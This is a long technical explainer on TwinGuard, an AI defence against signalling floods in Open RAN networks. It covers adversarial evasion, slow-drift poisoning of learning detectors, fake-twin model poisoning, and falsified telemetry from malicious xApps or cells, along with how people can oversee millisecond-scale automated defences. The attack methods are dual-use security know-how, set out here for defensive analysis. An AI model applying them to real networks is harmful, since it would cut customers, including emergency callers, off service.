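TwinGuard's agent chooses between responses, so an attacker can succeed by making it choose one that is too mild, without making everything look normal. In the earlier illustration, the agent's estimates were 2 for allowing a surge of requests, 4 for limiting their rate and 3 for blocking the xApp. If false telemetry raised the first estimate by slightly more than 1 and lowered the second by the same amount, the agent would allow the surge.

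There is some evidence that such agents can be fooled. *Rogue Cell* cites earlier attacks on a reinforcement learning agent that steers phones between cells. Altering the phones' measurements cut coverage by up to 50%. Jamming, which requires no access to the controller, cut it by up to 25%. The researchers made the agent more robust with adversarial training and a second method that penalised it during training. These results are more relevant to TwinGuard than those for classifiers, but the agent managed traffic rather than stopping attacks.

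An attacker may not need access to the controller either. *Rogue Cell* also cites an experiment in which phones sent manipulated signals that made an anomaly detector produce the wrong result.

If the telemetry is accurate, an attacker can hide a flood only by making the flood itself look normal. That may mean sending fewer messages, which also makes the flood less harmful. An attacker who falsifies the telemetry can instead flood the network at full strength while the reports show normal traffic. In the experiments on jammer detectors, the malicious xApp likewise changed only the record of the jamming, while the jammer kept transmitting.

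### False reports from a genuine cell

*Rogue Cell* describes an attack by the operator of one of the cells, without a malicious xApp. Companies increasingly share mobile networks, and an operator may earn money for each phone its cell serves on behalf of another company. The operator then has a motive to attract phones that would get better service elsewhere.

In the traffic-steering system described earlier, one xApp forecasts the service each phone would receive in neighbouring cells. The malicious cell trains a copy of this forecaster, uses it to find false measurements that lead to a forecast of excellent service, and reports them to the controller. The researchers tested this with six simulated cells, 50 moving phones and the O-RAN Software Community's controller. On average, the malicious cell received 248.5% more phones than in honest runs, or about three and a half times as many.

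The target was a forecasting model, not a defence, but the same method could hide a flood. Certificates and encryption would not prevent this. They can show that a report came from a particular cell and that nobody changed it on the way, but the cell itself may have sent false figures.

The researchers also built a detector for such reports, called MARRS. It uses autoencoders, which compress their input before they try to reproduce it, and works in three steps:

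1. One autoencoder for each cell compresses a short history of 11 measurements, such as the cell's data rate, the number of phones that arrived or left, and the average signal strength.
2. MARRS combines this compressed summary with the average of the summaries from all the other cells.
3. A second autoencoder uses the combination to reconstruct the cell's original measurements. If the error exceeds a threshold, MARRS marks the report as untrusted.

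The second step matters most, because false figures that look normal for one cell may not fit what is happening around it. In tests, MARRS had 99.2% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.978. It trains only on genuine reports, so it does not need examples of past attacks. But like the forecaster, MARRS is a trained model, and a malicious cell could try to shape its reports to fool both at once.

An extended version waits for several time windows and takes a majority vote to reduce false alarms. For example, if each honest window had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of causing a false alarm, three or more would do so in about one of every 100,000 groups of five windows. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, so the improvement would be smaller.

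Voting also takes time. If a new window ends every 50 milliseconds, the third suspicious one arrives 100 milliseconds after the first. A defence as fast as TwinGuard would have acted on the false data by then. An operator could let the defence take mild, reversible steps immediately but delay severe ones until the vote is complete.

### Poisoning what the defence learns

Poisoning corrupts the model itself, unlike evasion, which fools a model after training. An attacker might alter the training data at a software company that supplies xApps. Gajjar and colleagues point out that an app from a trusted supplier may still be compromised. The operator would then install a defence that works well in every test except against the attacker's kind of flood.

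A defence that keeps learning after installation gives an attacker more opportunities, because it can learn to treat a flood as normal if the flood grows slowly enough.

A simple detector shows how slow the attacker would have to be. Suppose it keeps an estimate of the normal request rate, and each minute moves that estimate a fraction a of the way towards the current rate. The attacker increases the rate by a fraction g each minute. The estimate follows, but always lags behind, and the ratio of the current rate to the estimate settles at:

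1 + g ÷ a

If a is 0.05 and g is 0.02, the ratio climbs to 1.4 and stays there. A detector that raises an alarm at 1.5 times the normal rate would never trigger, even though the attacker's rate doubles every 35 minutes and is ten times higher after about two hours. Any growth below 2.5% a minute would escape detection.

Lowering a would make the detector harder to mislead but slower to accept real changes. A better remedy is to add a fixed limit on requests, which an attacker cannot shift gradually.

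Poisoning can also happen when several sites build a twin together. *Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies a system in which each base station has its own small twin. The twins learn from local traffic and send their model settings to a server, which averages them into a global twin and sends it back for the next round.

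The attacker in this study adds fake twins, which is easier than breaking into real base stations. The fake twins have no access to traffic data, only to the initial and current versions of the global twin. Earlier attacks multiplied their settings by factors as large as a million, so a server could easily discard the result. The new attack keeps its false settings within a plausible range.

An invented example shows why this works. Seven honest twins send the values 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 11 and 12 for one setting, which average 10. Three fake twins each send 12, raising the average to 10.6. The server cannot reject the value 12 without also rejecting an honest twin. In the next round, all the twins start from the shifted average. The honest twins pull it back towards their own data, while the fake ones push it further away.

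The researchers' countermeasure estimates a normal range for each setting, removes the values outside it and takes a weighted average of the rest. Because the range adapts, the server can discard many values in one round and few in the next. In experiments with traffic data from Milan, both the attack and the countermeasure outperformed earlier ones.

This twin forecasts traffic and does not defend anything. Surrey has not described TwinGuard as having many twins that share what they learn, so the attack may not apply to it. The attack is more relevant to FedLLMGuard, the Portsmouth system mentioned earlier, which trains one model across several sites. It also assumes that fake twins can join. An operator that gave every base station its own credentials could keep most fake twins out, but a compromised base station would still have valid credentials.

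### When the twin copies a false network

A digital twin can be only as accurate as its data. *Adversarial threats to digital twin technology*, a taxonomy of weaknesses in twins used by many industries, lists edge computing, virtualised infrastructure and AI among the technologies that twins depend on. An attacker who compromises one of these may be able to change the twin without touching the real network.

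A compromised distributed unit could take part in a handover flood while reporting a normal number of handovers. The twin would then show a normal network, so nothing would prompt the agent to act. The attacker could also report a flood that isn't happening to make the agent block genuine users.

A slower method is to distort the twin's settings. If false telemetry caused the twin to model a queue as holding up to 20,000 messages when the real limit was 2,000, the agent would greatly overestimate how much time it had. The error could be hard to find because a twin can match the telemetry even when its settings are wrong, as OpenTwin did.

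Comparing the twin with telemetry cannot reveal false reports if both depend on them. The operator needs a second source, such as neighbouring cells. If 40 phones leave one cell, its neighbours should report about 40 arrivals between them. If the first cell reports only five departures, the operator should investigate the discrepancy.

This check fails if the attacker controls the reports from both cells, which takes only one compromised distributed unit if that unit runs both cells. But the central unit also takes part in those handovers and can keep its own count, so the attacker would have to compromise it as well.

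For subscription floods, the controller's own count of requests does not depend on base station reports. The count would still be vulnerable if the controller stored it in a database that other xApps could change.

### A compromised xApp beside the defence

A malicious xApp can interfere with a defence without falsifying any data. Chiejina and colleagues summarise two such threats from the O-RAN Alliance's security studies. An xApp can use so much of the controller's shared processing power that other xApps run short, or it can deliberately issue commands that conflict with theirs. The first would be a particular problem for TwinGuard, because a correct decision that arrives half a second late may be useless. The second could undo a countermeasure soon after the agent applies it.

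O-RAN's rules make it harder to install and misuse an xApp. Every xApp must have a certificate signed by the operator, the controller checks the software package for tampering, and access rules limit which data each xApp may use. But a valid signature only shows where the software came from. Harmful code can stay inactive during inspection and start later, and Gajjar and colleagues note that most controllers do not monitor how xApps behave after installation. They compare this to phone app stores, where malicious apps reach many users despite the stores' checks.

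Restricting xApps' permissions is probably the easiest protection. Both studies of jammer detectors relied on a malicious xApp that could write to the detector's data. Letting other xApps read those data but not change them would block this attack, whatever model the detector used. Hiding the detector's answers from other xApps would also make it harder to train a copy of the detector. Neither measure would help against a cell that sends false reports, and Gajjar and colleagues warn that operators can easily grant an xApp broader permissions than it needs.

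Researchers at Surrey have worked on some of these problems. Besides its signature detector, the layered defence by Shojafar and other researchers has a component that looks for falsified telemetry and another that checks xApps while they are running, which addresses the gap that installation checks leave. Surrey has not said whether TwinGuard includes any of these components. They would suit it well, since TwinGuard needs trustworthy telemetry and the announcement does not explain how it gets such data.

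The Surrey group also used a digital twin in 2025 to detect adversarial inputs, which are data altered to mislead a model. A twin suits this task because it predicts what the network should report next. An attacker would have to find changes that fool the model and also agree with the twin's prediction, which leaves fewer options. The advantage disappears if the attacker can feed the twin the same false data for long enough to change its predictions, so the twin would need at least some measurements from equipment the attacker does not control.

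## Can people oversee a defence that acts in milliseconds?

Nobody can approve a countermeasure within 100 milliseconds. People need about twice that long just to press a button when a light comes on, and an engineer would also have to read the alarm, find the cause and choose a response. But a wrong countermeasure can cut off customers. Someone may be unable to call an ambulance if the defence rejects new connections in their cell, and an emergency call may drop if it refuses a handover as the caller moves out of range.

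Waiting for a person can do just as much harm, because a flood that crashes a base station cuts off everyone it serves, including emergency callers. One of the subscription floods described earlier crashed a base station in about 22 seconds, and others were faster. Human responses take much longer, even under the accelerated timetable for attackers who use AI that Mo Cashman of the security company Trellix set out in November 2026. Defenders would have to identify an attack within 15 minutes, understand it within two hours and decide what to do within four, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn*. Cashman's team has sometimes started partial repairs within 20 minutes by putting tools in place beforehand.

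The first response to such a flood therefore has to be automatic. Base stations already schedule traffic and hand over phones without anyone's approval, so this is not entirely new. The response doesn't have to involve AI, since a fixed limit on requests is also automatic.

### What people can still control

Engineers can approve each action before it happens, supervise the defence and stop it or reverse its actions if needed, or set limits in advance on what it may do.

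Approval suits actions that can wait, such as permanently removing an xApp or installing a retrained agent. Supervision suits actions that do little harm in the minutes before someone reviews them. Within the first 100 milliseconds, only limits that engineers set in advance can apply. These limits might allow the defence to slow down an xApp but not remove it, or to restrict no more than 5% of a cell's phones at once.

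An operator can combine all of these. A defence might limit a suspicious xApp's requests for ten seconds and alert an engineer, who can lift the limit or extend it. Removing the xApp would require the engineer's approval.

Supervision works only if the engineer has time to look at the alarms and enough of them are real. An engineer who finds that nearly every alarm is false will soon dismiss them without reading them.

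### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose a defence makes one decision per cell every 100 milliseconds, or 25.92 million per cell in a 30-day month. Suppose 100 of those decisions fall during attacks, and the defence flags 99% of those 100 and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. These figures are assumed, since Surrey has published no false alarm rate for TwinGuard.

| | Decisions in a month | Alarms |
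|---|---|---|
| During an attack | 100 | 99 |
| During normal activity | 25,919,900 | 25,920 |
| Total | 25,920,000 | 26,019 |

Only about 0.4% of the alarms are real. The defence is accurate, but attacks are so rare that even a small error rate on normal activity produces far more false alarms than real ones. Better detection would hardly help, because catching every attack decision would add only one real alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 262,000.

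One cell would produce a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. A network of 10,000 cells would produce 100 false alarms a second, which no team could review.

Grouping alarms into incidents reduces the workload. If false alarms come in bursts of 50, each caused by a harmless five-second surge, the 25,920 false alarms become about 518 incidents a month, or 17 a day. But if the 100 attack decisions also belong to a single ten-second flood, only one incident in 519 is a real attack, an even smaller share than among individual alarms. Grouping alarms for an engineer doesn't delay the defence, because it has already acted.

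The defence could also make fewer decisions. If it made one a second, based on the ten latest readings, the same error rate would produce about 2,600 false alarms a month. But the response could come up to 0.9 seconds later, which is too slow for the fastest attacks.

### Waiting for a second alarm

Another remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. The table shows how often false alarms would still trigger action in a cell. The third column applies if errors are independent, and the fourth applies if half of all false alarms are immediately followed by another.

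| Alarms needed in a row | Added delay | False triggers a month, independent errors | False triggers a month, clustered errors | Chance of catching an attack at the first opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25,920 | 25,920 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 ms | 26 | 12,960 | 98% |
| 3 | 200 ms | 0.03 | 6,480 | 97% |

Waiting for a third alarm almost eliminates false triggers if errors are independent, but removes only three-quarters of them if errors are clustered. Clustering is more realistic, because a trainload of passengers that looks like an attack now will probably still look like one 100 milliseconds later.

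An extra 200 milliseconds makes little difference against a subscription flood that needs several seconds to crash a base station, but it would be too long against the connection-request storm that disabled a base station in about 150 milliseconds. Taking readings every 10 milliseconds would cut the delay to 20 milliseconds, but readings that close together are even more likely to repeat the same mistake.

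A different kind of evidence is usually more useful than another reading of the same kind. For example, if the base station reports a surge in load and the controller's own count shows that one xApp sent most of the requests, an innocent explanation becomes much less likely.

### Provoking the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence reacts can make legitimate users look like the source of a flood, so that the defence cuts them off.

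StormShield sometimes locked out a legitimate phone because its signal strength and distance from the antenna resembled the attacker's. An attacker could try to cause this by hiding a device in the victims' building and adjusting its power until its signal matched theirs. The base station might then reject new connection requests from everyone nearby.

An attacker can keep phones offline this way with very little effort. If a defence blocks a group of phones for 60 seconds after a tenth of a second of flooding, an attacker who sends one such burst a minute can keep the group offline while transmitting for only one six-hundredth of the time. StormShield uses longer blocks for persistent attackers, which let the attacker transmit even less often.

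An attacker could also exploit genuine surges. When a train arrives and 100 phones hand over at once, a few extra forced handovers could push the total above the alarm threshold. If the defence responds by refusing handovers in that cell, it cuts off the passengers. A malicious xApp could also make its competitors look like attackers. If it can make a base station restart repeatedly, all the honest xApps have to subscribe again each time, and a defence that only counts requests may block them. An attacker who can falsify telemetry could trigger the defence without a flood.

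Operators can reduce the incentive to provoke a defence by choosing countermeasures that do little harm if they hit the wrong target. For example, an attacker gains much less by provoking Abou Hasna and El Falou's defence, which only shortens a deadline and still lets legitimate phones connect.

### Keeping mistakes small

In the false alarm example, there are about 262 false alarms for every real one. If the defence acts on every alarm, it does more good than harm only if a correct response prevents more than about 262 times as much harm as a wrong one causes. Briefly delaying an xApp's requests could meet that condition, but shutting down a cell almost certainly could not.

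This is a reason to start with a mild response and move to a stronger one as evidence accumulates. The mild response may be enough. In the earlier example, the controller could process 1,000 messages a second and received 300 legitimate ones and 5,000 from the attacker. A limit that removed 90% of the attacker's messages would leave 800 a second in total, few enough for the controller to handle. The engineer would then have time to investigate.

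Every automatic restriction should also expire unless something renews it. If false alarms are independent and each triggers a one-second restriction, the cell is restricted about 1% of the time, compared with about 45% if each restriction lasts a minute.

Emergency calls require their own rules. A 5G phone gives a reason when it asks for a connection, and it can give an emergency as the reason. The base station can exempt those requests from a block and keep some places free for them. But it receives the reason before it has checked the phone's identity, so an attacker can also claim an emergency. The base station therefore needs to drop connections in the reserved places if they aren't completed within a short deadline. The operator could also forbid the defence from refusing handovers for calls already under way.

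To reverse an action, an engineer has to know what the defence did and why. A useful log would record the measurements the agent received, the response it chose, when that response was due to expire, and what happened to the network afterwards. The operator could also use the log to calculate the false alarm rate on real traffic, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

### Checking an action before it takes effect

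OpenTwin, the digital twin that Zhang and colleagues built, adds an automatic check between an xApp and the network. It works in four steps:

1. An xApp proposes an action, and a fast model in the twin predicts the network measurements that would follow.
2. The system adds a margin to the prediction, based on how wrong its recent predictions were.
3. It allows the action only if every result within that margin is safe, according to limits that the operator has set.
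4. After the action, it compares the real result with the prediction and adjusts the margin.

The last step follows a simple rule:

new margin = old margin + γ(e − α)

Here e is 1 for a miss, meaning the real result fell outside the predicted range, and 0 otherwise. The error budget α is the share of misses the operator will accept, and γ sets the size of each adjustment. The margin can't fall below zero. If α is 0.1 and γ is 1, a miss widens the margin by 0.9 percentage points and a correct prediction narrows it by 0.1. The margin therefore stays level only if one prediction in ten misses. When misses become more frequent, the margin grows and the system allows fewer actions.

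The system approves an action only if the whole predicted range is safe, so if an approved action turns out to be unsafe, the result was outside that range and counts as a miss. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the share of decisions that end in an unsafe approval cannot exceed α. The proof holds even if network conditions keep changing and the model predicts badly, although a bad model would make the system refuse almost everything.

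The condition "in the long run" is important because the bound includes an extra term that shrinks as decisions accumulate. If the largest possible error is 50 percentage points and γ is 1 (invented values), the extra term is 51 divided by the number of decisions. After 100 decisions it is 0.51, so the guarantee is very weak. After 10,000 it is about 0.005.

The team tested the system with an xApp that saves energy by switching cells off. In simulation, the safety rules capped each cell's load at 50% and set a minimum signal quality. An xApp that carried out every proposed action without the check broke those rules 34.6% of the time under steady conditions. With the check and a 5% error budget, unsafe approvals made up 0.16% of decisions in the worst scenario with changing conditions.

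Under changing or bursty traffic, the predicted ranges contained the real result about 84% to 85% of the time, below the 90% target. These runs lasted only 27 to 35 decisions, too few for the margin to grow enough. Unsafe approvals were still rare because most misses came at steps where the system had already refused the action.

The trade-off was that, even with a generous error budget of 30%, the system allowed only 47% of the actions that would have been safe and achieved about 40% of the possible energy saving.

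In a test with real radio hardware, the researchers required a download speed of at least 30 megabits a second and proposed weakening the signal by various amounts. The system approved reductions of up to 30 decibels and refused 35 and 40. When the researchers bypassed the check and tried the refused settings, the speed fell below the minimum at 40 decibels but just met it at 35.

The check takes about 7.5 microseconds, so it would fit easily into a response time of 100 milliseconds. Using it in a defence against flooding would be harder. When the system blocks a decision to switch off a cell, the operator only wastes some energy, but if it blocked every countermeasure during a flood, the flood would continue. A defence would need a fallback that is still allowed when everything else is blocked, such as a fixed limit on requests. Its model would also have to predict how an attacker would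 react to each countermeasure.

The error budget would also have to be far smaller. At ten decisions a second, a 5% budget permits about 1.3 million unsafe approvals a month in each cell. The real number would be much lower, because most decisions during normal activity would be to do nothing, but the guarantee alone does not rule out 1.3 million. An operator can't set the budget as low as they like, because with n calibration runs the system cannot certify a budget below 1 ÷ (n + 1). The team's longer simulations provided 39 runs, so the lowest budget they could certify was 2.5%. Certifying a budget of one error in a million would take about a million runs.

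The false success messages that Zhang and colleagues found are also a problem for anyone supervising such a system. A base station running OpenAirInterface reported carrying out commands it never applied. With another developer's software, a command took effect but the xApp never received confirmation.

An engineer relying on those messages could believe a block was in place when it was not. Worse, the engineer might cancel a wrongful block, see a message confirming the cancellation, and leave customers cut off. The team responded by checking what the scheduler actually did, and an operator's stop button needs the same kind of check.

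### When a defence causes the outage

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 that began in one of its defences. Its Bot Management system uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person. The model relies on a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to make that judgement. Cloudflare's software rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network so the defence can keep up with new attacks.

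According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database that morning, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that handles traffic had room for 200. When a file arrived with more than 200, that software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

Sites stayed up for customers on an older version of the software, but every request received a score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of real visitors.

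An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers began to investigate a minute later, but finding the cause took much longer. At first, only part of the database produced bad files, so the network kept failing and recovering. Cloudflare's status page also went down, by coincidence, which led some of the team to suspect an attack. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

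The outage came from an automatic update that reached every Cloudflare location within seconds, not from an attack. The model misjudged traffic only after its input broke. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published a month later, is a plan to introduce such changes in stages and reverse them automatically if something goes wrong. Before the plan was published, a change to another security tool caused a second outage, which affected 28% of the applications on the network for about 25 minutes.

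A mobile operator could likewise install a retrained agent in a few cells first and keep the previous version ready. It would also need to decide what happens if the agent fails. Cloudflare concluded that its software should have fallen back on safe default settings and let traffic through. In a mobile network, letting everything through would give attackers a reason to crash the defence and then flood the controller. Fixed limits on requests are a better fallback because they keep some protection without a learned model. The operator could switch to them whenever the agent stops responding or faces network conditions unlike those it trained on.

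The outage also showed how hard it can be to intervene. Cloudflare found that its own security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed to make repairs. Many customers could not log in to change their settings either, because the login page depended on a service that had failed. An operator's engineers therefore need a route to the controller that the defence cannot block.

### What European law requires

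Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the law classifies as high-risk (European Union, 2024). People must be able to monitor such a system, override its output and stop it safely. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the article requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. A defence that acted within preset limits under human supervision could therefore comply without human approval of each countermeasure.

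TwinGuard comes from a British university, so the Act would matter mainly if a supplier offered the system in the EU. Even then, TwinGuard might not count as high-risk. AI used in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component. Recital 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes".

The European Commission takes the same view in its draft guidance of May 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) lists three conditions for a system to be classed as high-risk. It must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, it must be part of running certain kinds of infrastructure, and the organisation using it must have official status as a critical entity. A mobile operator could meet the last two conditions, but a defence used only against cyberattacks would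 fail the first. The classification depends heavily on a system's purpose. In the Commission's examples, AI that looks for anomalies in data from an electricity grid is high-risk if it monitors critical functions such as grid stability, but AI that monitors the same grid for cyberattacks is not.

AI can also be classed as high-risk if it is part of a product that already has to meet EU safety rules, such as radio equipment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the cybersecurity exclusion covers only critical infrastructure. A cybersecurity component in a regulated product could therefore count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health or safety. The relevant failures in the draft include false positives and timing errors, but not minor loss of service. A defence that blocked emergency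 calls might meet this test, while one that only slowed downloads would not. The product must also require an outside assessment before sale, and the draft does not settle whether a base station with such a defence does.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

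None of these duties applies yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, and by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary, infrastructure systems in use before 2 December 2027 are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but it does not cover whether retraining a learning agent would count.

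## How far is this from protecting a live mobile network?

TwinGuard is probably several years from protecting a live mobile network. The University of Surrey plans to move it to larger simulated or physical networks with more cells. It describes this as a step towards deployment in 6G, which it expects in the early 2030s. The university has not announced a trial with an operator.

No follow-up to TwinGuard seems to have appeared since March 2026, but members of the team have published related work. *Service-oriented Attention HAPPO for xApps Coordination in Digital Twin Enabled AI-RAN* (He, Shojafar and Tafazolli, 2026) uses a digital twin to train four xApps to work together. The xApps control transmission power, radio capacity, access and beam direction. A decision took about a millisecond on a network emulator. A defence would have to share the controller with xApps like these, though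 the paper is not about attacks.

Two of TwinGuard's authors, Foh and Shojafar, also worked with Nokia on a way to check whether someone has tampered with an xApp after installation. In *rApp/xApp Attestation* (Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues, 2026), the controller sends the xApp a new value for each check. The xApp combines this value with its own program code to calculate a short fingerprint, and the controller compares the result with one calculated from a trusted copy.

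Checking a 10-megabyte xApp on FlexRIC took less than 40 milliseconds. The check caught altered and injected code but missed changes outside the code it measures. It would also pass an xApp whose developer had built in a flooding attack from the start, because the trusted copy would contain the same code. The team has not yet tested it with many xApps at once or on a busy network.

Shojafar also leads ORAN-TWIN, a project to build a digital twin for Open RAN. Its partners include Samsung UK and the mobile operator Virgin Media O2, so the Surrey group has industry contacts who could help with a trial. But the project's list of recent publications does not include TwinGuard, and its energy-saving demonstration was a simulation with six radio units and 20 users.

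### From a laboratory to an operator's network

TwinGuard would first need to work with real radio equipment. Hoffmann, Kulacz and colleagues (2026) did this with a different security xApp in *Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks*. It looks for failed transmissions, a sign of jamming, and responds by making the base station send data in a slower but more robust form. In tests where laboratory equipment imitated the cell and the radio channel, 94% of data blocks arrived at the first attempt with the xApp, compared with 62% without it.

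The team then tested the xApp with a radio transmitter and two commercial devices. It detected the simulated jamming, but the published results do not show the countermeasure working on this hardware. The team had switched to base station software that sends measurements only every half-second, which is far too slow for TwinGuard.

A national network has thousands of cells. At the telemetry rate given earlier for FlexRIC, 10,000 units would send about 6 gigabytes a second. An operator would have to divide the processing among many controllers, probably each with its own twin. A handover attack on the border between two controllers' areas might then appear mild in the data each one receives. Cells also differ, and an agent trained on a few similar ones could misjudge a different one, such as a cell beside a railway station.

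Moving to another maker's equipment could mean rewriting parts of the system. Hoffmann and colleagues found that most controller platforms implement only a small part of the O-RAN specifications and offer developers different programming tools. The base station software they chose connects to their xApp through its own interface instead of E2. They found this interface simpler, but an xApp written for it would not work on all other base stations.

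The next step would be a trial on a live network in which TwinGuard only advises. It would receive real telemetry and record what it would have done, and engineers would check those decisions afterwards. This would give the first false alarm rate on real traffic.

A trial to measure the false-alarm rate would need to last for months and cover many kinds of cell. If a system makes 3 million independent decisions during normal activity without a false alarm, its operator can be about 95% confident that the true rate of false alarms is below one in a million. At ten decisions a second, a single cell would reach 3 million in three and a half days. But decisions made moments apart are far from independent, and three quiet days would not include a football match, a storm or a major software update.

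A trial like this would reveal little about how well TwinGuard catches attacks, because there might not be any during the trial. The operator would have to stage some on a separate part of the network, where no customer could lose service.

Letting TwinGuard act by itself would make sense only after that, starting in a few cells with one mild, temporary countermeasure. Operators are in the early stages of adopting this kind of automation. In a 2026 survey by the research firm Omdia, 10% were running trials or pilots of AI agents that manage the radio network, and another 48% were evaluating the idea.

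### Who runs third-party xApps?

A malicious xApp can flood a network only if the operator has a near-real-time controller and lets the xApp run on it. Few commercial networks seem to meet both conditions.

Open RAN is spreading slowly. In *Open Network Index*, Attwood, Yigit and Gabriel (2026) surveyed 50 of the world's large operators for the consultancy Analysys Mason, in partnership with the computer maker Dell. Seventeen had deployed some form of Open RAN, but only four had a version with equipment from several vendors. Most of the recent growth came from operators buying open equipment from a single established supplier. These operators can add other companies' products later, but may not have any yet.

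The O-RAN Alliance is more optimistic in *Multiple operators are "getting their hands dirty" deploying O-RAN-based networks!* (2026). It reports that large deployments are under way, but acknowledges that operators often start with a few vendors and that many find the process slower than they expected.

Nobody seems to have published a count of commercial networks with third-party xApps. The best-known announcements concern rApps, which run on the slower, non-real-time controller. rApps typically work over minutes to hours, according to *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (RCR Wireless, 2025).

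- **AT&T** had replaced more than half of the radios in its replacement programme by March 2026, according to Soni (2026), in *AT&T Advances Open RAN Readiness*. It had also completed a call on its commercial network that combined Ericsson's processing equipment with another company's radios. Its third-party application is an rApp.
- **Rakuten Mobile** in Japan has a controller platform across its whole network. Rakuten Symphony (2026), its sister company, names two outside developers, both of which supply rApps. Rakuten invites developers to bring xApps too, but does not name any that are already running.
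- **Verizon** plans a nationwide controller from Ericsson, again for rApps, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout*.

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that near-real-time controllers and xApps are "limited to mostly open-source platforms". Some of these researchers work for a company that develops xApps, so they would have little reason to understate the market.

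For now, subscription flooding mainly threatens test networks and any private networks that run xApps. That could change, since 72% of the operators in Attwood and colleagues' survey expect to put AI functions in the near-real-time controller. But operators' plans often slip. In 2024, 41% of operators with the newest type of core network expected to have more than three vendors in it by 2027, but none had reached that number by 2026.

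Handover flooding does not require an xApp, so it could affect operators sooner. But if TwinGuard needs a near-real-time controller, as its use of FlexRIC suggests, many of those operators don't have one to run it on.

### The attacks operators face

Operators have more pressing worries than either flood. *Mobile network security requires resilience as well as defence*, GSMA's account of the mobile industry's 2026 security summit in Barcelona, covers ransomware, phishing, fraud and attacks after natural disasters, but does not mention floods of control-plane messages.

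After the Noto Peninsula earthquake in January 2024, Rakuten Mobile restored service to the main affected areas within two weeks, but parts of its network went almost two months without security updates. Operators also set up temporary base stations, which would be a hard test for a defence based on a digital twin. Very little about the network would look normal, and a false alarm could cut off people who needed help.

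Some attackers want the network to keep working. In the Salt Typhoon campaign, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into several telecoms companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced in November 2024 that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. In August 2025, security agencies from 13 countries said the hackers had used known flaws in routers to get in, then changed the routers' settings to keep their access.

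A flood detector would not have stopped this. Spies have no reason to overload a network they want to keep listening to, and the routers they broke into are outside the part of the network that TwinGuard monitors. Installing security updates and checking routers for unexplained changes would help much more.

Speakers at the Barcelona summit warned that AI lets less skilled people analyse weaknesses, adapt malware and run phishing campaigns, so operators may face many more attacks. AI also makes floods more likely and makes it easier for attackers to try many variations until one gets through. This makes it more valuable to have a defence that handles unfamiliar attacks and to fix flaws quickly. AI does not change how quickly a defence must stop a flood, because floods were already automatic and the time limit depends on when the equipment fails.

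More frequent attacks would also make each alarm more likely to be real. In the earlier example, 0.4% of a defence's alarms were real. Ten times as many attacks would raise that share to about 3.7%.

### A rogue unit on the inside

An attack published in October 2026 involves Open RAN equipment but no flood. Valiakos, Psaltis and colleagues (2026), in *Security evaluation of 6G-oriented and O-RAN networks through targeted attacks*, took over the link between a distributed unit and a central unit, known as the F1 interface. The attacker begins with access to the midhaul, perhaps through a badly configured switch or a dishonest employee, and then takes four steps:

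1. Record the message that the real distributed unit sends when it starts up, which contains its identifiers.
2. Send the central unit a forged message, apparently from the distributed unit, that closes their connection.
3. Start a rogue distributed unit that uses the same identifiers. The central unit accepts it as genuine.
4. Wait for devices to connect through the rogue unit, and read their traffic.

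The device in the experiment was a simulated electric car charger. The attackers could read its messages, including the codes that identify customers and the meter readings used for billing. The experiment did not test whether the attackers could also change the messages.

The attack works only if the operator has left the F1 link unprotected, and the attacker can read the data only if the operator has also turned off encryption between the device and the central unit. Valiakos and colleagues argue that some private industrial networks turn this encryption off to reduce the processing load on cheap modems. The whole test ran in virtual machines on one computer.

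A single forged message can close the connection, so there is no surge for TwinGuard to detect. TwinGuard might notice that a distributed unit had disappeared and come back, but that also happens after an ordinary fault or restart. The simple remedy, which needs no AI, is for the operator to turn on encryption and make the two units prove their identities to each other.

### Where researchers have hardly looked

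F1 is one of several parts of Open RAN that security researchers have mostly ignored. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, published in September 2026, compares the threats in the O-RAN Alliance's catalogue with a collection of studies that tested attacks or defences. The table gives some of the paper's counts.

| Part of the network | Threats in the catalogue | Studies with experiments |
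|---|---|---|
| Near-real-time controller | 77 | 25 |
| Non-real-time controller | 75 | 1 |
| O-Cloud, the computers and software that host the other parts | 72 | 0 |
| Management system | 48 | 0 |
| Distributed unit | 47 | 1 |
| Radio unit | 43 | 1 |
| Central unit | 34 | 1 |
| E2 interface | 2 | 6 |
| F1 interface | 0 | 1 |
| E1 interface, which links the two halves of the central unit | 0 | 0 |

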